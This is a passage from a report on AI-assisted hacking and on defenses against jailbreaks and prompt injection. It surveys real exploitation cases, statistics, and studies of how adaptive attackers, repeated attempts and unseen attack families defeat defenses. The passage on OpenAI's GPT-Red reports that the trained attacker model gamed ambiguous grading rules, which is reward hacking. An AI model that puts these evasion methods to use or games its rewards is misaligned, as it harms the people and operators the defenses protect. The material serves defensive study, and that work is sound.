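Mozilla concludes from results like these that flaws are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Any single version of a program does have a finite number of flaws, but Firefox changes constantly, and Mozilla's engineers wrote in May that they hadn't yet found all of its flaws.

### A beginner with two free models

Experts were behind all of these searches, but Greg Otto, a reporter at the security news site CyberScoop, tried one without any coding experience. *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* (Otto, 2026) describes how he found a flaw in six hours with two freely available models. The flaw was in an add-on, with more than 40,000 active installations, for the website software WordPress. A third party confirmed it within 24 hours of the report, and it now has a CVE identifier.

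The flaw was another new example of a known type of vulnerability. It could let an attacker trick a logged-in administrator's browser into making unwanted changes to a site.

One of the models, Google's Gemini Flash 3.8, helped choose the target. Otto wanted software that people actually used but that thousands of experts hadn't already examined. The model suggested WordPress add-ons, which account for more than 90% of WordPress vulnerabilities, and especially ones that manage files. It then explained what to look at and defined unfamiliar terms.

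The case shows that someone who can't program can now find a real vulnerability in widely used software, but it doesn't show how often this works. A journalist who spent six hours and found nothing would probably not have written the article, and other beginners who failed leave no public record. Otto is also a security reporter and knew which kinds of software attackers had exploited before, so a complete outsider might have needed longer.

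Otto concludes from one success that the barrier to discovery has disappeared for many kinds of bug. That is too little evidence, though Carlini and colleagues report something similar from inside Anthropic. Engineers there with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The engineers used a much stronger model than Otto did, and Carlini and colleagues don't say how many such attempts failed.

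Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, which experts and AI tools had already searched many times, while a beginner using free models found a real flaw in an add-on that had received much less attention. For an attacker who doesn't care which website to break into, the amount of popular software that nobody has searched properly may matter more than having the most advanced model.

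## AI-developed exploits in real attacks

Nearly all of those searches were by people who wanted the flaws fixed. Criminals and spies don't publish their results, so evidence about how they use AI comes mostly from companies that investigate break-ins. One of the most active is Google, whose Threat Intelligence Group (GTIG) tracks attackers.

An attacker might use AI to find a vulnerability, to write the exploit, or to run the break-in. Evidence that AI was used for one of these isn't evidence that it was used for the others. For example, a security company's agent may find a flaw and report it responsibly, and criminals may then exploit it without using any AI.

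### The zero-day of May 2026

Google's May 2026 *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* describes the first zero-day exploit that Google believed attackers had developed with AI. Well-known criminal groups were planning together to break into many systems at once. Their exploit targeted a popular open-source tool for managing computers through a web page.

Google's analysts inferred the use of AI from the exploit's code. It had a tidy textbook layout, many tutorial-style explanatory notes, and a severity score for the flaw that the analysts think a model made up. Criminals have little reason to put these in a private tool, but language models often add them unprompted. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped the attackers find the flaw and build the exploit, but it doesn't believe they used its own model, Gemini.

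These signs are much better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw, since a person could have found the flaw and then asked a model to write the code. Google adds that the flaw was a logic error, which language models are good at spotting and older tools tend to miss. That makes discovery by AI plausible, but human experts find logic errors too. SiliconANGLE (2026), a technology news site, called this the first confirmed case of its kind, which is a little stronger than Google's "we believe".

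The mass attack may never have started. Google found the exploit and told the tool's developers about the flaw, and a fix followed. Google says its discovery "may have prevented" the exploit's use. According to SiliconANGLE, the attackers had also made errors that probably hindered them. Nobody outside the group can tell whether Google's discovery or the errors mattered more, or how many systems a working version would have reached.

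In the same report, Google describes a North Korean group, APT45, that sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google observed the prompts themselves, which are more direct evidence of AI use than a script's style, but they aren't evidence that an attack followed.

### Google's figures for 2026

A single case can't show whether attacks are becoming more common. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), a statistical study that GTIG published on September 30, covers January to August. Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says*, reports that disclosures of new vulnerabilities rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google also counted the vulnerabilities that attackers had exploited. The last row of this table is the difference between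 the two rows above it.

| Monthly average | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All exploited vulnerabilities | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| N-days | 2.5 | 7 |

Attackers had exploited 141 vulnerabilities by the end of August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to the news site The Record. Google attributes the increase to the rapid exploitation of dangerous flaws, not "a flood of new zero-days". The monthly averages mostly support this, since exploited n-days nearly tripled, but zero-days still account for 3 of the 7.5 extra vulnerabilities per month.

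The rise in zero-days depends heavily on August 2026, when Google counted 22. Without that month, the 2026 average falls to about 9 per month, only slightly above the 2025 average.

In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days exploited in 2025, 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. They include only flaws that were exploited maliciously before a fix was public. The 2026 average of 11 per month comes to about 88 in eight months, so by the end of August the year had nearly matched the 2025 total. At that rate 2026 would end at around 130, well above the range of 60 to 100 they give for recent years. The autumn counts would help show whether August was a fluke or part of a real change.

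Charrier and colleagues linked only nine of the 90 zero-days to financially motivated groups. Among those they could attribute, they linked more to spyware companies and government spies, who can afford specialists. If AI makes zero-days much cheaper to develop, the share linked to financially motivated groups should grow. The May case would fit that pattern, but it is only one case.

### Are AI-found flaws more dangerous?

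Google also found that half of the vulnerabilities it considers likely AI discoveries allowed *remote code execution*, compared with 26% of all the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run commands on someone else's machine from a distance.

| | Likely found with AI | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Allow remote code execution | 50% | 26% |
| Low risk | 39% | 69% |
| Medium risk | 58% | 28% |
| Neither low nor medium | about 3% | about 3% |

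The risk ratings are Google's, and the last row is the share left after subtracting the low- and medium-risk flaws. The table suggests that AI-found flaws are more often of medium risk, but no more often of high risk. Google rates a flaw as high risk only when an attacker can exploit it reliably and without overcoming any major obstacle. Many of the flaws that allow remote code execution must fail that test, which would explain the gap between 50% and 3% in the first column.

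Woollacott (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw*, reports that high-risk vulnerability disclosures rose from 131 in January to 350 in August. But total disclosures also doubled, so the high-risk share rose only from about 2.6% to 3.3%.

Google's labels are judgments about how someone found a flaw, and Google says that public data undercounts AI discoveries. Any AI discoveries that Google missed are in the "others" column, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are. But Google thinks much of the difference between the groups comes from researchers pointing their agents at critical systems instead of scanning everything.

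Attackers have exploited some flaws found by AI. An autonomous agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. Within four days of the disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and five more groups joined within a week. AI's confirmed role here was in finding the flaw. The attackers may also have used AI to move so fast, but their speed alone doesn't prove it. Google treats the exploitation of AI-found flaws as an early sign, not yet a trend.

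A count from outside Google supports this. VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited vulnerabilities, compiled a list of 1,061 AI-discovered flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing and a research group at Berkeley. Poireault (2026), in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild*, reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them by mid-2026. That is 1.3%, about the same as for vulnerabilities in general. With only 14 cases, the true rate could be roughly 0.8% to 2.2%, so attackers might still exploit AI-found flaws somewhat more or less often than others, but a rate many times higher is unlikely.

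VulnCheck also found only one exploited vulnerability among those from Project Glasswing. However, only 126 of the more than 23,000 findings Anthropic had reported had become published vulnerabilities, so attackers had not yet had a chance to read about the rest.

### A tool that turns patches into exploits

Google's September study suggested that the rise in exploited n-days may be due to attackers finding it easier to use AI on flaws that are already public than to hunt for new ones. *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) reports that two months later GTIG had a direct example, a tool called exploit_agent that its analysts had found on a server the attackers left exposed. The tool uses several language models to turn newly published fixes for web software into exploits, then runs the exploits without waiting for a person.

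The same server held data taken from victims. The attackers seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites, and a note in the tool's settings was in Russian. In its previous report, in September, GTIG said it hadn't seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but it now says it has.

The server is good evidence that someone built such a tool and was breaking into websites, but weaker evidence of how well the tool worked. The attackers also kept ordinary break-in scripts there, so the stolen data could have come from those. "No human in the loop" describes only part of the operation, because a person still had to set up the tool and give it access to the models.

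The tool makes an old problem worse for people who haven't installed an update. A published fix protects those who install it, but attackers can also learn from it that every other copy of the software has a flaw. Owners of small websites could once hope that skilled attackers wouldn't bother with them, but there is less reason to hope so if a program can build the exploit and try it on one site after another unattended.

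Installing the update late may not be enough either, because an update closes the flaw but doesn't necessarily remove an attacker who has already used it. In September, after attackers had exploited flaws in Citrix's NetScaler products, Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, told customers to look for signs of a break-in before they updated.

According to Riley, attackers were already exploiting two flaws in PaperCut's print-management servers as zero-days in late August. Within a day of the flaws becoming public, security researchers and the firm Huntress had used language models to build working exploits. Four days after disclosure, another firm, GreyNoise, was tracking a campaign that went on to hit hundreds of organizations. In one of them, the attackers controlled the whole network within minutes of getting in.

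The attackers in that campaign probably used language models to build their exploits, but this is an inference. What the researchers did within a day shows that the attackers could have done the same. It doesn't show that the attackers needed AI, since somebody had already exploited the flaws before they were public.

### What the counts leave out

These figures cover only detected attacks. Charrier and colleagues say this about their own count and expect to revise it as investigators discover past incidents. Flaws in routers and other devices at the edge of a network are probably undercounted because most of those devices can't run the usual detection software.

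Detecting the use of AI is harder still. Google learned about the May exploit's origin from notes the criminals had left in the code, and it found the November tool on a server its owners had left unprotected. Attackers have also used ready-made AI agents in live break-ins, including one at a US aerospace organization, and Riley reports that these agents leave many traces when nobody restrains them. The known cases may therefore come mostly from careless attackers.

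Analysts can also overcount AI attacks. Ordinary programmers now use AI to write much of their code, so signs of AI in an attacker's script will soon mean very little. An analyst who counts every such script as an AI attack would find a huge increase even if the attacks hadn't changed.

Disclosures can rise without a matching rise in attacks. Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, gives an example from Talos, the threat-intelligence unit of the network company Cisco. Microsoft published about 100 security advisories per month until June 2026, but 975 in September and 1,415 in October. Talos counted three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws as already exploited when Microsoft published them.

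Many of these observers also sell security products. Google announced its November findings on a page, *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026), whose title and description promote a Google security product. Talos recommends Cisco's tools in the same post as its figures. The findings may still be true, and Google has published some that don't help its sales, such as its September statement that it had seen no fully autonomous attacks. But security companies have more reason to publicize alarming cases than dull ones, and outsiders can't examine most of the evidence.

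The best check is the public catalog of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, kept by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. CISA sells nothing, but its catalog also depends on someone noticing the attack. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counts 324 additions to the catalog in 2026 up to November 27, compared with 224 in 2025.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
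| Published vulnerabilities (Talos) | Reported on October 20, 2026, compared with a year earlier | up 105% |
| Exploited vulnerabilities per month (Google) | January to August 2026, compared with 2025 | up about 70% |
| Additions to CISA's catalog (KBY Technologies) | 2026 to November 27, compared with 2025 | up 45% |
| Additions to CISA's catalog (Talos) | Same period as Talos's figure for published vulnerabilities | up 37% |
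| Vulnerabilities exploited within 31 days of publication (VulnCheck) | First half of 2026 | roughly steady |

Exploitation has grown more slowly than publication on every measure. Using Talos's two figures, the number of exploited flaws per published flaw fell by about a third. Some of that fall may be temporary. VulnCheck found a median of 80 days between a flaw's publication and evidence that attackers had used it, so the exploitation of many flaws published in the summer and autumn may not have been recorded yet.

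VulnCheck's steady count seems to conflict with Google's account of rapid exploitation, but the dates may explain part of the difference. VulnCheck's figures stop in June, and 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Additions by Month* shows that the sharpest rise in CISA's catalog came later. CISA added about 25 vulnerabilities per month from January to August and 39 per month from September to November. The total for those three autumn months was 118, about double the 58 added in the same months of 2025. However, CISA may list a flaw well after the first attack, and its catalog doesn't record whether the attackers used AI.

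The sources also give different totals for exploited vulnerabilities. For the first half of 2026, VulnCheck lists nearly 500 and CISA added 146 to its catalog, while Google's average implies a little over 100. Because the sources use different rules and see different attacks, growth within one source is more informative than a comparison of totals between them.

### New methods or faster use of old ones

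So far, the public record mostly shows faster use of known methods. The May exploit used a previously unreported flaw, but the flaw was a logic error, a kind of mistake programmers have long known about. The exploit also worked on only one product, so it was a new attack rather than a new attack method.

The November tool comes closer because it can produce attacks on many targets, but there is no sign that an agent invented it. Attackers were studying published fixes to find the flaws behind them long before language models existed. But the tool lets this work continue without a skilled person, which could matter a great deal.

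It is hard to say how much of the extra speed comes from AI. Charrier and colleagues had already noticed that Chinese espionage groups were exploiting flaws sooner after disclosure, and suspected the groups had become quicker at developing and sharing exploits. In VulnCheck's data, the median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, but the share of exploited flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Attackers seem to have become faster at exploiting public flaws, but no more likely to exploit flaws before disclosure.

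A really new method would also be slow to show up in incident reports. Investigators recognize attacks partly by comparing them with earlier ones, so an attack unlike them could go unnoticed or be recorded as an unexplained break-in. The lack of new methods in these reports is therefore reasonable evidence that they aren't common, but poor evidence that nobody has one.

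## Whether defenses trained on known attacks stop new ones

Developers can train a defense only on attacks they already have, so its value depends on how well it stops new ones. Researchers test this in three ways. In this table, an *attack family* is a group of attacks that work by the same idea.

| Test | Attacks in training | Attacks in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Some attacks from a family | Other attacks from that family |
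| Left-out family | Several families | A family missing from training |
| Adaptive attacker | Any | Attacks designed against this particular defense |

A defense can pass one of these tests and fail the next. In a same-family test, it may do well by recognizing a phrase or layout that the whole family shares, which is no help against a family without it. A left-out-family test can reveal that weakness, but it still uses a fixed list of attacks, which people usually made before the defense existed. An adaptive attacker keeps searching until something works. If *s*(*a*, D) is the chance that attack *a* succeeds against defense D, then

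fixed-list score = average of *s*(*a*, D) over the attacks on the list

adaptive score = highest *s*(*a*, D) among the attacks that the attacker can find

Suppose a defense stops 999 of 1,000 attacks and the last one always works. The average is 0.1%, but the highest value is 100%.

Results on commercial models can differ widely between attack families. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, tried 19 attacks on six models. Three well-known jailbreaks that give the model a fictional persona almost never worked on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. They did worse than asking directly for the harmful content, probably because developers had trained the models against personas. But an attack from another family got GPT-4o to comply with 98 of 100 harmful requests and Claude Sonnet 4 with 60. That attack had 36 tries per request and the persona attacks had five, but this difference is unlikely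 to explain such a large gap.

### Leaving out a whole family

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most encouraging results. Its defense learns to strengthen or weaken the output of a fifth of the model's attention heads, the components that carry information between parts of a text, without changing the model's weights. In the smaller of two main experiments, it learned from 30 examples: 15 harmless requests, five plain harmful ones, five jailbreaks written by people and five made with GCG.

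They then tested it on nine types of attack, six of which were not used in training. On average, five open models rejected 96.6% of the attacks with the defense and about 71% without it.

Five of the six attack types missing from training are similar to GCG. They also use the target model's internal calculations to search for text that breaks it, and one is an extension of GCG. Only PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the prompt in ordinary language, works in a clearly different way. The defense still helped a lot against PAIR, raising the rejection rate for its attacks from 47% to 100% on the Vicuna model and from 30% to 82% on OpenChat.

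An unseen attack can also be easier to stop than a familiar one. On OpenChat and DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model, the defense rejected more than 90% of each of the five GCG-like attacks, which it had not trained on. It rejected only about 73% of new jailbreaks written by people, even though it had trained on others from that family. A defense's score on an attack family left out of training therefore depends heavily on which family the researchers leave out.

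*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) covers attacks that try to make a model reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The researchers trained a detector on three of four attack families and tested it on the fourth, repeating this until each family had been left out once. The detector caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. All four families have the same goal, so the detector may have learned to recognize that goal rather than the attack methods. Jailbreaks have many possible goals, which probably makes them harder to detect this way.

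Another approach is to train a model on the parts that attacks are made of. In *Beyond Surface-Level Detection*, Pu, Li and colleagues (2025) broke 13 jailbreak techniques down into 21 basic manipulations, or "meta-operations", such as translating a request into another language. They trained models to read the whole prompt, look for these manipulations and work out what the user really wants before answering. A second stage of training rewarded the models for spotting manipulations that weren't on the list.

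On two Qwen models, four attacks that were missing from the defense's training succeeded 2% to 6% of the time, compared with 72% to 94% without a defense. R2D, a rival defense, did much worse against the same four. On the smaller Qwen model and one of the two benchmarks, the four attacks succeeded against R2D 18% to 38% of the time, while three older attacks succeeded 2% to 12% of the time.

The names of those four attacks were new to the model, but the list of 21 manipulations may already have covered most of what they do. That would support the theory behind the defense, which is that new attacks mostly rearrange old parts. RedDarwin's reuse of old mechanisms is also consistent with this theory. But the theory may not fully explain the defense's results, because SafeDecoding, an existing defense that adjusts the model's choice of words as it writes, held the same four attacks to between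 8% and 11% in the same setting.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* also treats an attack as a combination of skills that hide the attacker's intent. It finds that the attacker has inherent advantages, so a limited set of parts does not necessarily favor the defender.

A defense can also work without learning from any attacks. *DoubtProbe* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is based on the idea that a jailbreak has to hide a harmful request in a form that the target model can still piece together. The system turns each request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone and compares the two versions. If the rebuilt version lacks something important, the original may have been hiding it. Some jailbreaks are written so plainly that nothing is lost, so the system also checks the original request directly. It reduced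 average attack success from 23.7% to 3.3%, although 10% of the jailbreaks in one set still succeeded. It wrongly blocked 1.9% of harmless requests.

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) present evidence against broad generalization in *Beyond AUROC*. They trained a simple classifier on a model's internal signals, using 800 harmless and 800 harmful prompts, then tested it on 12 families of jailbreak missing from the training set. When set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless messages, the classifier caught between 40% and 71% of the attacks on average, depending on the model. It missed nearly every attack from one family on three of the four models. A much cruder filter, which only measures how unusual the text is, caught all of that family's attacks on two of those three models.

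This result looks much worse than AttentionSwitch's, partly because the two studies measure different things. A classifier's score counts only the attacks it flags, while AttentionSwitch's 96.6% includes attacks the model would have refused anyway. AttentionSwitch was also trained on some jailbreaks, and Obidov and colleagues measured its false refusals on standard sets of prompts, not on messages from real users.

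### Attackers who know the defense

Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, most of them with more than 90% success. Three of the defenses add instructions to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four are filters, and two rely on a check the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Adaptive attacks defeated all four kinds of defense. Fixed attacks on AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against two of the prompting defenses, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Against Meta-SecAlign, the hardened model family that agents in *Claudini* later broke too, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adaptive ones. The filters did slightly better, but adaptive attacks succeeded 71% of the time against the best one.

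Unlike a fixed list of attacks, an adaptive attacker can search extensively for one that works and can use knowledge of the defense. One experiment separated the effects of the two. Against one defense with a secret check, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% of the time when the attacker knew all about it. Search alone accounted for most of the attacks' success, so keeping the defense secret would probably not have protected it.

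The defenses may still be useful despite these figures. Nasr and colleagues picked the attack most likely to work against each one and deliberately ignored how much computing it needed. They accept that filters can stop casual attackers, but argue that a developer who reports a near-zero attack success rate on a public benchmark has learned very little about how the defense would hold up against a determined attacker.

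People were still better attackers than automated search in October 2025. Nasr and colleagues ran a competition with more than 500 participants, who collectively broke every case in a selected set, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. The comparison favors the participants, because a case counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. Agents have improved considerably since then, so the comparison may already be out of date.

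Obidov and colleagues tested AttentionSwitch against attackers that could query the defended model. They trained this version only on plain requests, 15 harmful and 15 harmless. It rejected 85% of the attacks on average, compared with 59% for the undefended models. However, the attackers were GCG and PAIR, general methods that nobody had redesigned for this defense. Nasr and colleagues criticize this kind of test as too weak, so 85% is probably an upper estimate.

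Newer commercial models resist adaptive attackers better, though not completely. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li had three leading models attack and defend in 21 scenarios. Attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time on the first message, and 8.3% to 19.0% of the time when the attacker had 15 rounds to learn from the replies. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had similar overall results, but in one scenario attacks succeeded 60% of the time against Opus and only 7% against GPT-5.4. Together, the three attacker models found up to 2.4 times as many different successful attacks as the best one found alone, so a test with a single attacker model would have missed many weaknesses.

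Panfilov and colleagues want automated attack research to be the minimum test for any new defense, but a defense that survives one automated search may still fail against another. Nasr and colleagues warn developers not to make beating automated attacks the goal, because repeatedly adjusting a defense until it beats one attacking program is like training it on another fixed list of attacks.

### Repeated attempts

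Repetition alone turns a 1% chance of success into 95% over 300 independent attempts. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1%, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and needs only 69 attempts for an even chance. If a better defense cuts *p* to 0.1%, the attacker needs 693 for an even chance. The tenfold cut in *p* therefore means the attacker needs about ten times as many attempts, which is valuable if the defender can limit or notice them.

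Part of the rise that Jain and colleagues found could come from the extra tries alone, even if the attacker ignored every reply. By the formula, if 1% of first messages succeed against a model, at least one of 15 independent tries would succeed up to 14% of the time. The top of their range, 19.0%, is more than repetition should produce from a 1% start, which suggests that learning from the replies did help.

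But the formula is badly wrong when some requests are much easier than others. Luo and Han sent 100 harmful requests to each model with no jailbreak and counted how many worked at least once. The last column of this table applies the formula to the five-try result, as though every request had the same chance of working.

| Model | 5 tries | 15 tries | 36 tries | 80 tries | Formula's prediction for 80 |
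|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 58% | 83% | 94% | 98% | about 100% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46% | 56% | 63% | 67% | about 100% |
| Llama 3 | 16% | 22% | 26% | 27% | 94% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 7% | 8% | 11% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5% | 5% | 6% | 9% | 56% |
| Llama 2 | 4% | 7% | 9% | 9% | 48% |

GPT-4o answered a few of these requests fairly readily and refused most of them no matter how often they were repeated, so repeating a request mostly works when the model was already likely to answer it.

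*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for this by letting *p* vary between requests according to a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. For large *k*, the share of requests that still resist then shrinks roughly in proportion to

*k*^(−α)

where a small α means that many requests are nearly impossible. If α is 0.1, doubling the number of tries breaks only about 7% of the requests that still resist. But this applies to an attacker who keeps trying the same request. An attacker who will settle for any success can pick a new request at random each time, and the simple formula then works with the average *p*. Someone who sends prompt injections to thousands of different companies is in roughly that position.

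Attempts can also fail to be independent because they are effectively identical. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that in part of its experiment the target gave the same reply every time, so the many attempts there amounted to one. The paper reports fixing this and rerunning the whole experiment. An adaptive attacker violates the independence assumption in the opposite way, since each failure can make the next attempt more likely to work.

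*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) points out that a judge's mistakes accumulate in the same way. If the judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, independently each time, a model that gave only harmless replies would still have a 63% chance of being counted as jailbroken after 100 attempts.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) notes that anyone can raise the success rate of any jailbreak by repeating it and counting a request as broken after one success. The resulting rate measures how many goals the attacker reached, not how often a single attempt works.

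### The price in false refusals

A defense can stop every attack by refusing everything, so its attack success rate means little without its rate of false refusals. Obidov and colleagues report that after one kind of fine-tuning, OpenChat rejected 99.95% of attacks but gave helpful answers to only 1.2% of ordinary requests. With AttentionSwitch and 30 training examples, the models still answered 97.7% of ordinary requests. They refused 10.1% of harmless requests that merely sound harmful, such as a question about shooting a goal in football, compared with about 8.6% without the defense. With 120 examples, they refused 13.0% of these harmless requests.

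False alarms matter more for filters because nearly all messages are harmless. If one message in 1,000 were an attack, a filter that catches 60% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless messages would raise about 83 false alarms for every attack it caught.

Tehabsim and colleagues found that developers can easily underestimate how often a detector flags harmless messages. They tested four detectors that read a model's internal signals, along with the crude filter for unusual text. Each gives a message a score and flags it if the score is above a threshold. The researchers set the thresholds on a standard collection of clean, well-written instructions, so that 5% of harmless messages would be flagged. On messages from real users, one detector, MTK, then flagged 12% to 27% of the harmless ones.

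Resetting the thresholds using real users' messages lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to about 5%, but MTK also caught fewer attacks. Its average detection rate fell from 97% to 57% on one Llama model and from 93% to 74% on the other. With the false-alarm target at 1%, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average on any model.

A small change in the threshold can decide whether a whole family of attacks gets through, because attacks from one family can have nearly identical scores. On one model, MTK caught 11% of one family's attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4%, and all of them at 7.6%. MTK's score for ranking attacks above harmless messages was excellent, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem.

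### Learning from a few examples of a new attack

AttentionSwitch seems well suited to learning quickly from attacks that get through, which matters if no defense can anticipate every attack. Its weakest results were on human-written jailbreaks, after training on only five of them. With 20, rejection rose from 74% to 94% on OpenChat and from 73% to 99% on the DeepSeek model, though the larger training set also had more examples of everything else, which may have helped. Training on 30 examples took about a minute on average.

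Other systems leave the model unchanged and update a set of rules. In *Self-Evolving Defense* (Le, Gondi and colleagues, 2026), a judge model reads the full record of each task after an agent finishes it. If the agent did something harmful, another step turns the failure into a general rule about what to check and how to respond. The system groups the rule with related ones and adds the most relevant rules to the agent's instructions on later tasks.

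They tested this against AutoDAN-Turbo and X-Teaming, two attack systems that revise their prompts after seeing the defended agent's replies. The table gives attack success rates.

| Model and attacker | No defense | Best of four fixed defenses | Self-Evolving Defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, AutoDAN-Turbo | 98.0% | 79.7% | 17.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, X-Teaming | 50.0% | 35.2% | 7.8% |
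| GLM-5.2, AutoDAN-Turbo | 30.3% | 23.1% | 7.1% |
| GLM-5.2, X-Teaming | 15.6% | 10.1% | 8.5% |
| Kimi K3, AutoDAN-Turbo | 19.4% | 12.2% | 10.4% |
| Kimi K3, X-Teaming | 28.1% | 13.9% | 10.5% |

The new defense had the lowest rate in every row, with little loss of performance on ordinary tasks. DeepSeek's agent did as well as before or better on most of them. But the memory started empty on each benchmark and learned only from the attacks in that benchmark. The results therefore show that the defense learns quickly within a stream of similar attacks, but not that a rule learned from one family of attacks stops another. The attackers also adapted only to the agent's replies and didn't attack the memory itself, although Le and colleagues mention earlier work in which false experiences corrupted agents of this kind.

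*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has an agent write new detection rules after an attack gets past the existing ones. Before a rule goes into use, a separate program tests it on known attacks and harmless text, and sends it back if it misses too many attacks or blocks too much harmless text. On a benchmark of injection techniques that the starting rules didn't cover, fixed defenses remained vulnerable, while the new rules substantially lowered attack success against three agents.

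The test on harmless text matters because each added rule could block something by mistake. Even the starting rules blocked 12.9% to 19.4% of harmless conversations on one benchmark, while the other defenses blocked at most 9.7%. The 12.9% to 19.4% range is consistent with four to six mistakes in only 31 conversations, so the true rate could be quite different. On another benchmark, the system raised no false alarms.

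Training on new examples can also weaken a defense against old attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced a third of the harmful examples that one source had supplied to MTK with examples resembling an attack family MTK was missing. On Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other 11 fell from 79% to 73%, a loss that a developer testing only the new family would have missed. On Mistral, the same change reduced detection of the target family from 44% to 32% and detection of the others from 47% to about 10%.

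Defenders also have to update their defenses after an attack. *What Victims Take Away* (2026) studies players who defend their own models against prompt injection while attacking other players' models. After a successful attack, later attacks from the same family worked 55% of the time if the defender had changed nothing, and less often if the defender had changed something, usually the model's instructions. But victims came back within a week to attack, test or change a defense after only about a quarter of the successful attacks. An automatic system wouldn't depend on the victim coming back, but it would still have to detect the attack.

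Quick updates can't fully make up for a weak model. AutoDAN-Turbo succeeded 19.4% of the time against Kimi K3 with no added defense, only slightly more often than against DeepSeek V4 Flash with Self-Evolving Defense. Nasr and colleagues draw a similar lesson from image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of attacks soon failed against new ones. Classifiers became meaningfully robust only when fresh attacks were generated against them throughout training, and only to the kinds of attack used.

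## Training a model against an automated attacker

Training a language model on fresh attacks from start to finish, as researchers did with image classifiers, requires a source of attacks that improves as the model does. *GPT-Red*, a paper OpenAI published in July 2026, describes such a source: a trained attacker that the company had used to make its GPT-5.6 models resist prompt injection.

Developers had previously relied on collections of attacks written by human testers, taken from real incidents, or generated by a language model not specially trained to attack. These collections are limited in size, so a model trained on them can overfit, learning their particular patterns while remaining vulnerable to other attacks. Testing with them also doesn't show what an adaptive attacker can do. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark for agents that browse the web, replayed attacks succeeded against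 GPT-5.5 on only 0.49% of tasks, the lowest rate among seven models. When the attacker had up to 64 attempts per task and could revise the attack each time, it succeeded on 65.23%.

### One round of training

In self-play, GPT-Red trains alongside several defender models. OpenAI built most of the scenarios from tasks that it already used to train agents, such as searching the web, reading email and editing code. A round has six steps:

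1. The training system picks a task, a defender, a place in the task where an outsider could plausibly put text, and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking private data.
2. GPT-Red drafts an attack, tries it on the defender, looks at the result and revises the draft. These practice attempts don't count towards the score.
3. GPT-Red submits a final attack, and automatic checks decide whether it is valid.
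4. If it is, the system inserts the attack into the task and the defender carries on from there.
5. The attacker earns a reward if it achieved its goal. The defender earns one if it ignored the injection and finished the user's task.
6. Reinforcement learning adjusts both models so that behavior that earned a reward becomes more likely.

If the defender were rewarded only for resisting attacks, it could score well by ignoring everything it reads, which would make it useless as an agent. So it must also finish the task to earn the reward.

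The validity checks keep the attacks realistic. A real attacker can write a web page or an email, but can't change how the agent's search tool works or edit the user's instruction files. GPT-Red may therefore change only one tool result or a few ordinary files. Programs and language models check that each attack stays within these limits, and an invalid attack receives no reward. In the jailbreak scenarios, further checks reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have, as well as requests that already contain the harmful material and only ask the model to rework it.

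Without these checks, the attacker would probably learn to cheat, because cheating is easier than finding a real weakness. OpenAI considers the checks highly effective, but bases this on a qualitative review, not a measured error rate. Some reward hacking still got through in the direct prompt injection scenarios, where the attackers often exploited ambiguous rules or quirks in the grading. OpenAI has since improved the grading in its tests to reduce this, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

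GPT-Red also has access to information that an outside attacker would usually lack. It can see the user's latest message and often the probabilities that the defender assigned to each piece of text, which show when an attack is close to succeeding. This access makes GPT-Red more useful for training, but it also makes its success rate a less reliable estimate of how often an outside attacker would succeed.

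### Why one defender was not enough

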